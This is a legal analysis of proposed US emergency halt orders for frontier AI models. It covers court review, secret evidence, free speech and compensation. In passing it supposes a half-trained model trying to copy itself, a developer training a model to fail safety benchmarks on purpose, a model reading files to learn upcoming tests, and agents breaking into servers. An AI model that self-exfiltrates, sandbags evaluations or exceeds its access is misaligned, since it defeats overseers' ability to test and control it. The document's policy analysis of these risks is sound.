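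Congress can usually make a developer under a halt order wait for court review. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), a Boston meat dealer had sold beef above the wartime price limit. Congress had required all challenges to the limits to go to one special court and barred courts from suspending the limits in the meantime. The Supreme Court upheld the dealer's conviction, reasoning that Congress could choose to burden sellers temporarily rather than risk inflation. A lawyer for the Commerce Department would compare the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without review to that arrangement.

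Unlike Yakus, who could have taken his objection to the special court, a developer whose provisional order lapsed might never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. Wilfully breaking the order would still be a crime. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), which concerned men prosecuted for returning to the country after deportation, the Court held that an administrative decision cannot play a critical part in a criminal conviction unless it was open to meaningful review. An executive charged with breaking an order that had since lapsed would have a strong defense under that case.

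### An order that lapses unless a judge confirms it

In some other emergencies, American law already lets an official act first and has a court review the decision soon after. The Attorney General can approve urgent surveillance of a suspected spy without a warrant, but must apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use what it learned. The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act, which public health lawyers drafted in 2001 for states to adopt, lets officials isolate an infectious person immediately. They must petition a court within ten days, and the court must hold a hearing within five days of the petition.

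ARI's 72-hour order follows the same pattern, but leaves the judge's deadline to Congress. If the government had three days to file, and the judge had five more to hold a hearing and two more to rule, Marlow would have an answer by day 10. By then testers could repeat their prompts a thousand times, and the judge could ask Marlow's engineers why a narrower restriction would be enough. Calder Labs' half-trained model would be a harder case, because nobody could explain its behavior in ten days. The judge could still check whether the evaluators' account was accurate and whether the order covered more than the danger required. Commerce could then hold its longer technical hearing while the order stayed in force.

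The judge would need to examine the evidence afresh, because confirmation that tested only whether the Secretary had been unreasonable would add little to the review that the FRONTIER Act already offers after a final order. The law would also have to specify what happens if the judge misses the deadline. Letting the order lapse would protect the developer from a slow court, but a dangerous model could go back online only because a judge was ill. One extension of a few days, with written reasons, would cover most such cases.

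Some developers will accept an order, as the pesticide makers did, and a hearing would then be unnecessary. The law could let them agree in writing to a longer order, much as Rule 65 lets a defendant do with a restraining order. Officials might press a company to sign, so the judge should still receive a copy of the agreement and the evidence.

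## Can an order rest on classified or confidential evidence?

An emergency halt order can probably rest partly on classified evidence that the developer never sees. The D.C. Circuit has let officials act on such evidence if they give the affected party the unclassified part and a chance to answer it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether secret evidence alone is enough. The FRONTIER Act would give developers more than the courts require, because the Secretary of Commerce would have to hand over all the material the order is based on at the hearing. But the bill doesn't say what happens if some of it is classified.

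### Why officials would keep evidence secret

Suppose an intercepted message shows that a foreign group is using Marlow 3 to plan an attack on the power grid. If Commerce quoted the message in its order, the group could work out that American agencies were reading its messages and change how it communicates.

Some government tests are also secret. Under President Trump's June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing, officials use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026). A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and a developer that knew them could train its model to fail them on purpose while the dangerous ability remained.

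Other test details would help attackers, such as the prompts that made Marlow 3 explain how to attack grid software. Officials have good reason to keep these prompts from the public but little reason to keep them from Marlow, which has to block them.

Evidence can also contain trade secrets. If they belong to Marlow, Commerce can close the hearing to the public. A rival's secrets are harder to handle. The report behind the June order against Anthropic came from researchers at Amazon, which sells AI models of its own. A company like that might supply results from an unreleased model to show that Marlow 3 is unusually dangerous, and it would not want Marlow to see them. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for an official to disclose such information without legal authority.

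### What the courts have accepted

In August 2002, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that two Saudi pilots, Tarek Jifry and Maan Zarie, were security risks. The FAA moved to revoke their American pilot certificates. The pilots appealed, and an administrative judge ordered the agencies to list the documents they were withholding and make key witnesses available for questioning. A week later the FAA dropped the case, and the two agencies published new rules under which a TSA notice automatically suspended a certificate. The agencies applied the new rules to both men the same day. This time, the judge considered only whether the TSA had properly notified them.

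The documents the pilots received left out the facts behind the accusation, and the pilots replied that they could not rebut evidence they had not seen. The D.C. Circuit upheld the revocations in *Tarek H. Jifry and Maan H. Zarie v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Rogers, 2004). The judges had read the classified reports in private and found the basis for the TSA's conclusion "obvious". They considered the pilots' interest in flying foreign aircraft outside the United States minor compared with the need to stop terrorists using planes as weapons.

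Secret accusations can be wrong, however. Two other pilots got their certificates back after their airline apparently persuaded the TSA that they were not a risk, according to AVweb's *TSA Groundings Appealed*. In December 2003, Congress passed a law giving pilots who were US citizens administrative and judicial review, according to the FAA's *Ineligibility for an Airman Certificate Based on Security Grounds* (2005).

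Ralls, an American company owned by Chinese citizens, did better in 2014. It had bought four companies formed to develop wind farms in north-central Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, restricted access to the sites and stopped construction. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies, as Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014) recounts. The D.C. Circuit held that he had taken Ralls's property without due process, because the government had not let the company see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

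The ruling did not require the government to share classified information, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek* (2014). After the ruling, the government gave Ralls unclassified documents but at first still insisted on the sale, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required more in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012). The Treasury had frozen an Oregon charity's assets in 2004 while investigating it for supporting terrorism. The court let the department use classified evidence but held that it should have reduced the unfairness where it safely could, for example by writing an unclassified summary or by letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the file.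 The charity still lost on this point because the judges read the secret file and concluded, without knowing what the charity would have said about it, that more disclosure would not have changed the result.

Courts prefer to avoid the problem by deciding on the public record. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) revoked a Chinese-owned company's authority to operate telephone and data lines, citing cyber threats and broken promises (Justia, *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. FCC*, 2023). The commission also offered classified surveillance evidence, and the government asked a separate court to rule that it could use that evidence. The D.C. Circuit (2023) upheld the revocation on the unclassified evidence alone, and held that the company had no right to a live hearing or to demand the government's documents. In a companion case, *USA v. China Telecom (Americas) Corporation* (2022),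 the D.C. Circuit vacated the other court's ruling on the surveillance because the dispute no longer mattered.

The government also filed classified material for the judges alone when TikTok challenged the 2024 law that required its Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The material included the transcript of a congressional hearing, and TikTok received only a redacted version, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Filing Classified Transcript Ex Parte and Filing Amended Redacted Transcript* (2024). In its *TTI v. Garland Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024), TikTok objected that the government's defense had relied heavily on such filings. The challengers had also asked the court to appoint a special master, an outside expert who could recommend factual findings.

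The D.C. Circuit (2024) denied that request as moot because it upheld the law on the public filings alone. The court accepted the classified material but said it had not relied on it. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court also rejected TikTok's free-speech challenge without considering the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch approved of the Court's decision not to consider it, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns" and suggesting that Congress consider a procedure for it.

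### What remains unsettled

Under the D.C. Circuit's decisions, Commerce would have to give Marlow the unclassified evidence and consider its written answer, but could show the rest only to judges. In an earlier case about listing terrorist organizations, which the court followed in *Jifry*, officials could give notice after acting if they convinced a court that earlier notice would endanger security. These minimum requirements come from the Constitution, so they would probably also apply to Homeland Security under the AI Kill Switch Act, which doesn't give a company any right to see the evidence.

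The law is less clear when the unclassified evidence is too weak to support the order. In a 2010 case about an Iranian opposition group, the D.C. Circuit noted that none of its terrorist-listing cases had decided whether an order could depend critically on undisclosed classified material. *Jifry* comes closest to allowing this, but the court did not decide whether the pilots, who lived abroad, had any constitutional rights. A developer with American property and five million users would have a much stronger claim to those rights.

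An AI emergency could easily force courts to decide this question, which they avoided in the TikTok case. By then the government had spent years investigating and negotiating, and much of its case was in unclassified statements by intelligence and FBI officials. In an AI emergency, Commerce might have had only two days to build a case, with a single intercepted message as evidence.

### Ways to let the developer answer

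An unclassified summary is the simplest remedy. If Marlow learned from it that testers got usable instructions for attacking grid software in 6 of 50 attempts, it could run similar tests and reply. A summary saying only that officials had "materials available" to them, as the TSA told the two pilots, would be useless. The department writing the summary wants to win, so somebody neutral should compare it with the file.

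A lawyer with a security clearance can read the file itself and question the people who produced it. But clearances often take months, while the FRONTIER Act requires a hearing decision within 30 days of a request. Developers that work for the military may already have cleared staff, but a cleared lawyer still could not discuss the file with an engineer who lacked a clearance. The government also decides who gets a clearance. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms that had represented his opponents, though federal district judges ruled against him.

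Having a judge read the file alone protects secrets best and takes the least time, but is also most likely to leave a technical mistake uncorrected. Suppose the tests on Calder Labs' half-trained model were classified. The judge would see that the model tried to copy itself in 3 of 20 trials, but might not realize how much it mattered that the evaluators had left a working password in a file. Calder's engineers would point this out immediately if they could see the evidence.

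At the Supreme Court argument in the TikTok case, Justice Gorsuch said that American allies often let lawyers see secret evidence, according to SAN's *Supreme Court justices express concern about ‘secret evidence’ in TikTok case*. In the United Kingdom, which has one of the most developed systems, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party in a closed hearing. After reading the evidence, the advocate generally cannot talk to that party about the case without permission. The United Kingdom formerly used control orders to restrict terrorism suspects' movements and contacts. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, ruled that people under these orders must be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocate useful instructions.

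Many of the advocates themselves told the government in 2011 that closed hearings were inherently unfair. The case of Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, supports another criticism, that governments claim to need secrecy when they don't. In 2009 the British Treasury barred UK financial firms from dealing with the bank, without hearing from the bank first. The UK Supreme Court held a closed session at the government's request, found that the secret material made no difference, and ruled for the bank in 2013.

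Special advocates would suit AI cases only if they had their own technical experts, because most of the useful objections would be about how testers ran an experiment. They would still be better than a judge reviewing the evidence alone, and Congress could have a group of them cleared before any emergency.

### The gap in the FRONTIER Act

The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July lets Commerce redact published orders to protect national security and send Congress a classified annex. The hearing clause has no similar exception and requires the Secretary to make available "all information on which the Secretary relied in issuing the order". A court would probably treat the omission as deliberate, since the same section addresses classified material in two other places.

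*Greene v. McElroy* (1959) would also help the developer. An engineer had lost his security clearance, and with it his job, because of statements by people he could not question. The Supreme Court held that officials could not use such a procedure unless Congress or the president had explicitly authorized it. Commerce would reply that the Constitution gives the president control over access to national secrets, and that Congress would have said so clearly if it wanted officials to give those secrets to a private company.

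Commerce would most likely try to prove its case without the secret material, as the government did against China Telecom. If the Secretary had seen an intercepted message, the department would say that the order relied only on the tests. Nobody outside the government could easily check that claim, and the hearing might not cover the evidence that persuaded the Secretary. If the tests were weak evidence, Commerce would have to declassify something, get Marlow's lawyers cleared quickly, or let the order lapse.

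It could also refuse. Marlow would then have trouble challenging the provisional order in court, because its complaint probably falls outside the bill's exception for constitutional claims. Marlow could cite the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), which required clear and convincing evidence that Congress meant to bar constitutional claims, but the bill's wording is explicit enough that Commerce would probably win.

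The right to see the evidence is also limited to what the Secretary relied on for the provisional order. Commerce could gather new evidence during the next month and use it for the final order or a renewal. It would have to explain the facts in writing, but the hearing clause would not require it to hand over the underlying material.

Congress could close most of these gaps by extending the right to final orders and renewals, and by letting Commerce withhold classified material only if a hearing officer with a security clearance, from outside the department, confirmed that a summary gave the developer enough information to respond. If no such summary were possible, Commerce could rely on the secret material for a narrow restriction but not for a full halt. For a rival's trade secrets, Commerce could follow its existing practice in disputes over unfairly cheap imports, where it lets each side's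 lawyers see the other's confidential business data if they promise not to share it with their clients.

### When the developer knows more than the government

In most secret-evidence cases, the government has learned about the other side's associates through spying. In an AI case, the evidence is mainly about the model, which its developer usually knows better than anyone else. This makes disclosure more valuable, because the developer's engineers are the people most likely to spot a mistake, and it often makes secrecy less necessary. Marlow already has the model and its users' conversations, so even a rough description of the evidence would let its staff repeat a test or search the logs.

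| Secret material | Reason to keep it from Marlow | What Marlow could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence about a planned attack | It could expose the source | The type of attack and approximate dates, so that staff can search the logs |
| Classified benchmark | Marlow could train the model to beat it | Scores, topics and a few sample questions |
| Prompts that produced dangerous answers | Almost none | The prompts, with a ban on publishing them |
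| Marlow's own trade secrets | None | Everything, in a hearing closed to the public |
| A rival's trade secrets | The rival would lose its advantage | Full data for outside lawyers and experts, a summary for the company |

Officials can reasonably hold back a few tests for later. If Marlow received every question, it could correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the wider problem. Commerce could therefore disclose the tests behind the order and use new ones to decide whether to lift it. Secrecy is also easier to justify if officials suspect someone inside the company, or if the model can read the company's files and might learn how the next test works.

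Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not require the developer to disclose anything at the hearing, so Marlow could challenge the government's 50 attempts without mentioning 5,000 internal tests that had worse results. A fair hearing would need disclosure from both sides, and the hearing officer should be free to assume that any results Marlow withheld were bad for its case.

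## Does the rule against prior restraint of speech protect AI models?

The rule probably protects the answers a model gives its users, but it gives a training run little or no protection. The Supreme Court has not decided whether anything an AI model produces is speech. An order to shut down a whole public service because of its answers would be the easiest to challenge. If a court applied the safeguards it requires of censors, the FRONTIER Act's delay of court review would probably violate them.

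### Stopping speech before it happens

A prior restraint forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), officials used a public-nuisance law against a Minneapolis newspaper that had accused them of protecting gangsters, and a judge barred the owner from publishing any more "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" issues. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4. It said the officials could sue for libel but could not suppress the paper. It allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing troopship sailing dates in wartime.

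Forty years later, the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused in *New York Times v. United States* (1971). Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he would allow such a restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. A halt can be justified even when the probability of harm is small, but a small probability falls far short of Stewart's test. Court orders had still kept the Times from publishing for 15 days before the ruling.

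In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out largely from unclassified sources. The judge reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would violate its rights, but wrongly letting it publish could lead to nuclear annihilation. The restraint lasted about six months, until a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information and the government dropped the case. Mark and Scher note that no higher court ruled on it. They add that the judge knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas nobody has demonstrated a comparable AI disaster.

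The rules for censors come from a Baltimore cinema. Ronald Freedman showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court threw out his conviction because the state's system did not ensure a quick ruling by a judge. In an earlier Maryland case, the first court review had taken four months. Under *Freedman*:

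- a restraint before a court rules must be brief and have a fixed limit
- the court must decide promptly
- the censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film

### What in an AI system could be speech

Source code, the text that programmers write, has the strongest claim to protection. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules classed it as a munition and required a licence. A federal judge ruled in his favor in 1996. Three years later a Ninth Circuit panel agreed that his source code was speech and found that the licensing rules lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026), the opinion is not a precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the rehearing was never finished after the government loosened the rules.

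In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also protected source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It told judges to consider what the code does, too. The Second Circuit did so in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), after a hacker magazine posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. Emergency halt orders would rarely raise the question of whether publishing code can be banned, since a developer could normally keep publishing its code while its model was halted.

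Published weights are harder to classify. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the version of a program that a computer reads, because people don't exchange ideas by reciting trillions of numbers. A developer could reply that the First Amendment protects a song even though nobody reads the numbers in the music file. But the file always plays the same song, while the weights can produce a poem or a working cyberattack, depending on the request. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

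The leading ruling on whether a chatbot's outputs are speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself, and she blames his conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the company compared its chatbots to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Courthouse News reported, and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they were "at this stage".

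AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* unfortunate, and the free-speech group FIRE called its First Amendment analysis cursory. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Later cases have not settled the question. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube over harm to a child, reasoning that the jury had punished the design of their products, not the content on them. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts that people suing AI companies will use the same argument. In October, a widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University was still arguing in federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).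 These plaintiffs seek damages for past harm. If AI outputs are speech, the government would have a harder case, because a halt order would stop the speech in advance.

Users' right to receive the answers may be the stronger claim, because it does not require a machine to have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The American readers had First Amendment rights even though the foreign senders probably did not. The Free Speech Center reported that Judge Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' right, even though she had not decided whether they were receiving speech. Mark and Scher object that hearing a tree fall does not turn the crash into speech. The comparison seems weak, since a user asks a model a question and gets a meaningful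 answer.

Training has the weakest claim to this protection. FIRE argues in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that developers express themselves when they choose training data, fine-tune a model or write its filters. That may be true of the choices, but running 100,000 chips for twelve weeks is mostly an industrial process. A developer's best precedent is a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a handful of newspapers. The government can suppress speech by targeting the materials needed to produce it. But Minnesota had singled out the press, while an order against a model that tries to escape is unrelated to publishing.

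### Content, conduct and function

Courts apply strict scrutiny to a restriction aimed at content, such as a ban on discussing one subject. The government must show that it has a compelling reason and has restricted no more speech than it needs to. A rule aimed at conduct or function, such as a limit on the volume of loudspeakers, faces only intermediate scrutiny. The rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

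*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court said compiling a feed of other people's posts is expression, and Texas could not interfere just to get its preferred mix of views. An official who halted Marlow 3 because of its political answers would probably lose under that reasoning. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but wondered whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI tool. Government lawyers would raise the same doubt about Marlow 3's answers, since nobody at Marlow wrote them.

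In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law forcing the app's sale, without using the government's classified filings. The Court assumed that the law affected speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, whatever they said on the app. The justices accepted the government's prediction that China might take the data through TikTok, although nobody had shown that it was already doing so.

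Commerce would cite that forecast to defend a halt order. But the justices stressed that their TikTok ruling was narrow. The TikTok law also gave the owner 270 days to sell, and two courts ruled on it before it took effect. A developer facing an emergency halt order would have neither protection.

### Four orders

The table applies these rules to Marlow 3, which gave testers instructions for attacking grid software, and to Calder Labs' half-trained model, which tried to copy itself.

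| Order | Speech it would stop | Likely test | Risk of losing on free-speech grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Calder's training run | Little or none | Intermediate scrutiny at most | Lowest |
| Block Marlow 3's answers about attacking grid software | Answers on one subject | Probably strict scrutiny | Moderate |
| Forbid Marlow to release the weights | The weights, if they are speech | Intermediate scrutiny if aimed at function | Moderate, and the hardest to predict |
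| Switch off Marlow 3 | Every answer to five million users | Disputed | Highest |

Calder's staff could still publish their code, describe their results and criticize the order. Calder would have a serious claim only if officials had objected to the opinions the model was learning.

The block on grid questions would stop much less speech than a full shutdown, but it singles out a subject, so a court may well apply strict scrutiny, which the block would probably survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban that covered even teaching terrorist groups how to settle disputes peacefully, and did not require proof that an attack was coming. Mark and Scher think the case supports restrictions on AI help with biological weapons, though some courts may find the risk of losing control of a model too abstract. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion of publicly available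 information would help show that the block was no wider than necessary. The block would be hardest to defend if its filter were so crude that it kept engineers from asking how to protect the grid.

A ban on releasing weights looks most like the *Progressive* case, because it forbids publication and a release allowed by mistake could not be undone. The government would cite *Corley* and argue that it cared only about what the weights do when somebody runs them. That argument would probably be enough to uphold the ban if Commerce had shown that the model was dangerous. If a court instead applied Justice Stewart's test, the government could easily show that the harm was irreparable but would struggle to show that it was immediate, since an attacker would first have to download and adapt the model.

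To defend a full shutdown, the government would cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop New York officials from closing an adult bookshop that people were using for prostitution, since the officials were not targeting the books it sold. *Arcara* would be a strong precedent if Marlow 3 had been breaking into other companies' servers. But Commerce wants to stop Marlow 3 because of the content of its answers, and a full shutdown would also block millions of harmless answers that a partial order would allow.

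### The best argument on each side

Developers' best argument is that if a model's answers were not speech, an official could halt a model for criticizing the president and call the order a safety measure. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues for protecting AI output mainly because leaving it unprotected lets the government decide what an AI may say. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) adds that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), in the newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, described the June export controls as a prior restraint or a licensing system because Anthropic needed official approval to keep operating its models.

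The government's best argument is that free-speech law usually assumes a person must act on words before they cause harm. A reader of Morland's article would still have needed plutonium and a factory to build a hydrogen bomb. An AI agent, by contrast, can write an attack and carry it out. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not trying to inform anyone. Even FIRE, in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, accepts that the First Amendment may treat an agent's actions differently from a chatbot's mistaken advice.

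A court could accept both arguments by asking whether officials fear the model's own actions or what people might do with its answers. The order against Marlow 3 was based on the second fear, which raises a real free-speech problem.

### Would 45 days without a judge satisfy *Freedman*?

The *Freedman* safeguards would not apply to every halt. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that content-neutral permit rules for events in parks did not need them. An order against Calder would probably not need them either, but an order forbidding Marlow 3 to discuss attacks on grid software probably would.

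The 45-day limit on an order is fixed, and courts have accepted longer ones. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court required customs officers to go to court within 14 days over imported pictures they considered obscene, and gave the judge another 60 to rule. But under section 8, as *The Frontier Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes it, Commerce could stop Marlow 3 from discussing a subject for 45 days and let the order lapse without ever going to court.

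The bill fails *Freedman* on the burden of proof as well as on prompt court review. The Secretary has to justify the order only at the department's own hearing, and in court Marlow bears the burden. In *Thirty-Seven Photographs*, the Court upheld the customs law by reading deadlines into it. A judge could hardly do that here, because the bill expressly takes away the court's jurisdiction.

Marlow might be able to raise this on the first day, since the exception for constitutional claims covers a claim that section 8 itself is invalid. Freedman won similarly by attacking the whole system, although the censors would have passed his film. The main obstacle is *Moody*, where the Court said that a law is invalid as a whole on free-speech grounds only if its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Commerce would point out that many orders under section 8 would stop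 training or internal use, where little or no speech is at stake. If that argument succeeded, Marlow would probably have to wait for a final order before challenging how section 8 was applied to it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would also fail the *Freedman* test, because the company has to sue and the order has no end date. ARI's 72-hour order comes closest to meeting it, because the government must go to court and the order has a fixed time limit. Congress could apply those two requirements to any order that restricts what a model may tell its users or forbids the release of weights, and leave a slower process for other orders.

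## Who should pay when a halt turns out to be a mistake?

Under current US law, the developer would almost certainly bear the loss from a mistaken halt. The federal government is generally immune from damages claims over policy decisions, even when they rest on poor evidence. Courts also rarely treat a temporary ban as a taking, an interference with private property that the Constitution requires the government to pay for. Neither House bill would change this. Congress has sometimes chosen to pay for official mistakes, and it could cover part of the loss through a fund for developers who reported their problems honestly.

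### Why a suit for damages would probably fail

If a judge found a halt order against Marlow unlawful, the judge could set it aside but could not award lost sales, because the Administrative Procedure Act covers only relief "other than money damages". Marlow would probably have to pay its own lawyers too, since the main law that reimburses legal fees for parties that win against the government excludes companies worth more than $7 million.

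The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States when its employees negligently cause harm. But it excludes any claim based on a "discretionary function", meaning a decision in which an official has room to make a policy choice.

Chilean fruit growers ran into this exception after a poisoning scare in 1989. An anonymous caller told the US embassy in Santiago that fruit bound for America would contain cyanide. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided the call was a hoax, but the embassy received a second, more specific one. On March 12 an inspector found two grapes with punctures and white rings. Technicians in Philadelphia mashed both grapes whole and got three positive results for cyanide. A laboratory in Cincinnati could not confirm the finding from the leftover mash or from a third damaged grape. Early the next morning the FDA commissioner barred all Chilean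 fruit and ordered that fruit already on sale be destroyed. EBSCO's *United States Bans Chilean Fruit After Cyanide Scare* puts the cost to Chile's fruit industry at about $200 million.

The growers and exporters filed about 2,400 claims. The FDA took the full six months the law allowed, then denied them all, according to *Case of Sour Grapes Shows Suing the FDA Doesn't Pay*. The claimants sued, arguing that the technicians had violated the laboratory manual by using up both grapes and by not writing down their observations as they worked. In the Third Circuit's *Fisher Bros. Sales, Inc. v. United States of America* (1995), seven of the thirteen judges ruled against them. The majority held that the commissioner's decision had caused the loss, and that deciding when the evidence was good enough to act was a policy choice.

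People still dispute whether the order was a mistake. The court only assumed the technicians had been careless, because the growers never got a trial. GAO's *Food Tampering* (1990) found that the tests were sound, although the cyanide in the grapes was not enough by itself to make anyone ill. The error is easier to see in a 2008 case, when the FDA warned people about tomatoes during a salmonella outbreak that investigators later linked mainly to peppers. A South Carolina tomato grower sued, and in 2016 it lost under the same exception in *Seaside Farm, Inc. v. United States*.

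Calder Labs, tested by evaluators who left a working password in a file, would be in much the same position as the Chilean growers. It could argue, as the six dissenting judges in the Third Circuit did, that following a laboratory procedure involves no policy. It might also do better in another court, since in 1993 the Eighth Circuit revived a suit over a careless federal warehouse inspection even though officials had made a licensing decision afterwards. But Calder would still have to prove that Commerce would not have halted the run if the evaluators had done the test properly.

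People harmed by an official's mistake used to be able to sue the official personally. When the Supreme Court let Chicago officials destroy poultry in 1908, it relied partly on the owner's right to sue them afterwards for the value of any meat that had been good. Since 1988, a federal statute has turned most such suits against federal employees into suits against the government, which can then invoke the discretionary-function exception. A developer could reasonably argue that courts should require an earlier hearing now that damages no longer make up for a mistake.

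### When an emergency order counts as a taking

In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, US Army engineers blew up oil terminals to keep the enemy from using them. The government later paid the oil companies for their fuel and vehicles but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that it owed them nothing more, citing the old rule that officials may destroy one person's property to stop a fire from spreading through a town. Officials who deleted a model's weights to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing them would rely on this case.

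The rule's reach outside wartime is less certain. In 2024 the Court declined to hear the case of a Texas woman whose house police had wrecked while pursuing a fugitive. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the Court had not settled the important question of whether such an emergency excuses the government from paying.

Most halt orders would destroy nothing, so the leading case is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Planners had banned almost all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they worked out how to protect the lake. The owners argued that even a temporary total ban always requires payment. The Supreme Court disagreed and told judges to weigh the owner's economic loss and reasonable expectations, along with the nature of the government's action. It feared that a duty to pay for every delay would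 push officials into hasty decisions, though it suggested that bans of more than a year deserve special skepticism.

A 45-day provisional order would almost certainly pass that test. Repeated renewals could keep a model off the market for more than a year, and the model might be obsolete by then, whereas the land at Lake Tahoe was still there when the ban ended. But the Court wrote in 1992 that owners of personal property, unlike landowners, should expect that a new regulation might make their property worthless. A developer would have a stronger claim if officials seized its weights or chips, because in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Court treated the physical appropriation of growers' raisins as a taking without weighing those factors.

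Businesses that sought compensation for pandemic closures mostly lost. Pennsylvania's highest court relied on *Tahoe-Sierra* in April 2020 when it rejected a claim over the governor's closure order. The Fifth Circuit did the same in 2022 with a claim from a Mississippi tanning salon that its city had shut for several weeks. Landlords were more successful. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most takings cases against the federal government, let them pursue a claim over the national eviction ban because it had forced them to house tenants who were not paying. An order to switch off a model is more like the salon closure, because it doesn't force the company to let anyone occupy its property.

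The best precedent for a developer seeking compensation is probably *Yancey v. United States* (1990). During an outbreak of avian flu, a federal quarantine left a Virginia couple unable to sell eggs from their healthy breeding turkeys, so they sold the flock for slaughter. The Federal Circuit upheld their compensation. Marlow would cite the case if tests showed that its model had never been dangerous, but it would have to show a loss as complete as the couple's.

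### Where Congress chose to pay

The Mizokami family of Colorado were the country's largest growers of summer spinach. In August 1962 the FDA reported that two of their shipments contained heptachlor, a pesticide it did not allow on spinach at any level. Independent chemists, including the inventor of heptachlor, tested samples for the family and found none. The FDA then used a more sensitive test and admitted its error on September 24. That season the family ploughed under 335 acres of good spinach.

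The Tort Claims Act barred their suit because it also excludes claims over misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements by officials. So in 1964 Congress passed a law for this one family, over the objections of the Justice Department and the FDA's parent department. The committees refused to accept that "a mistake by the Government should be borne by the individual harmed" because no general law provided a remedy. In *Mizokami v. United States* (1969), before the United States Court of Claims, government lawyers still blamed the losses on a weak market. The court awarded the family $301,974.33 of the $543,879.96 it had claimed, seven years after the faulty test. An AI developer would face the same argument if a rival released a better model during the halt.

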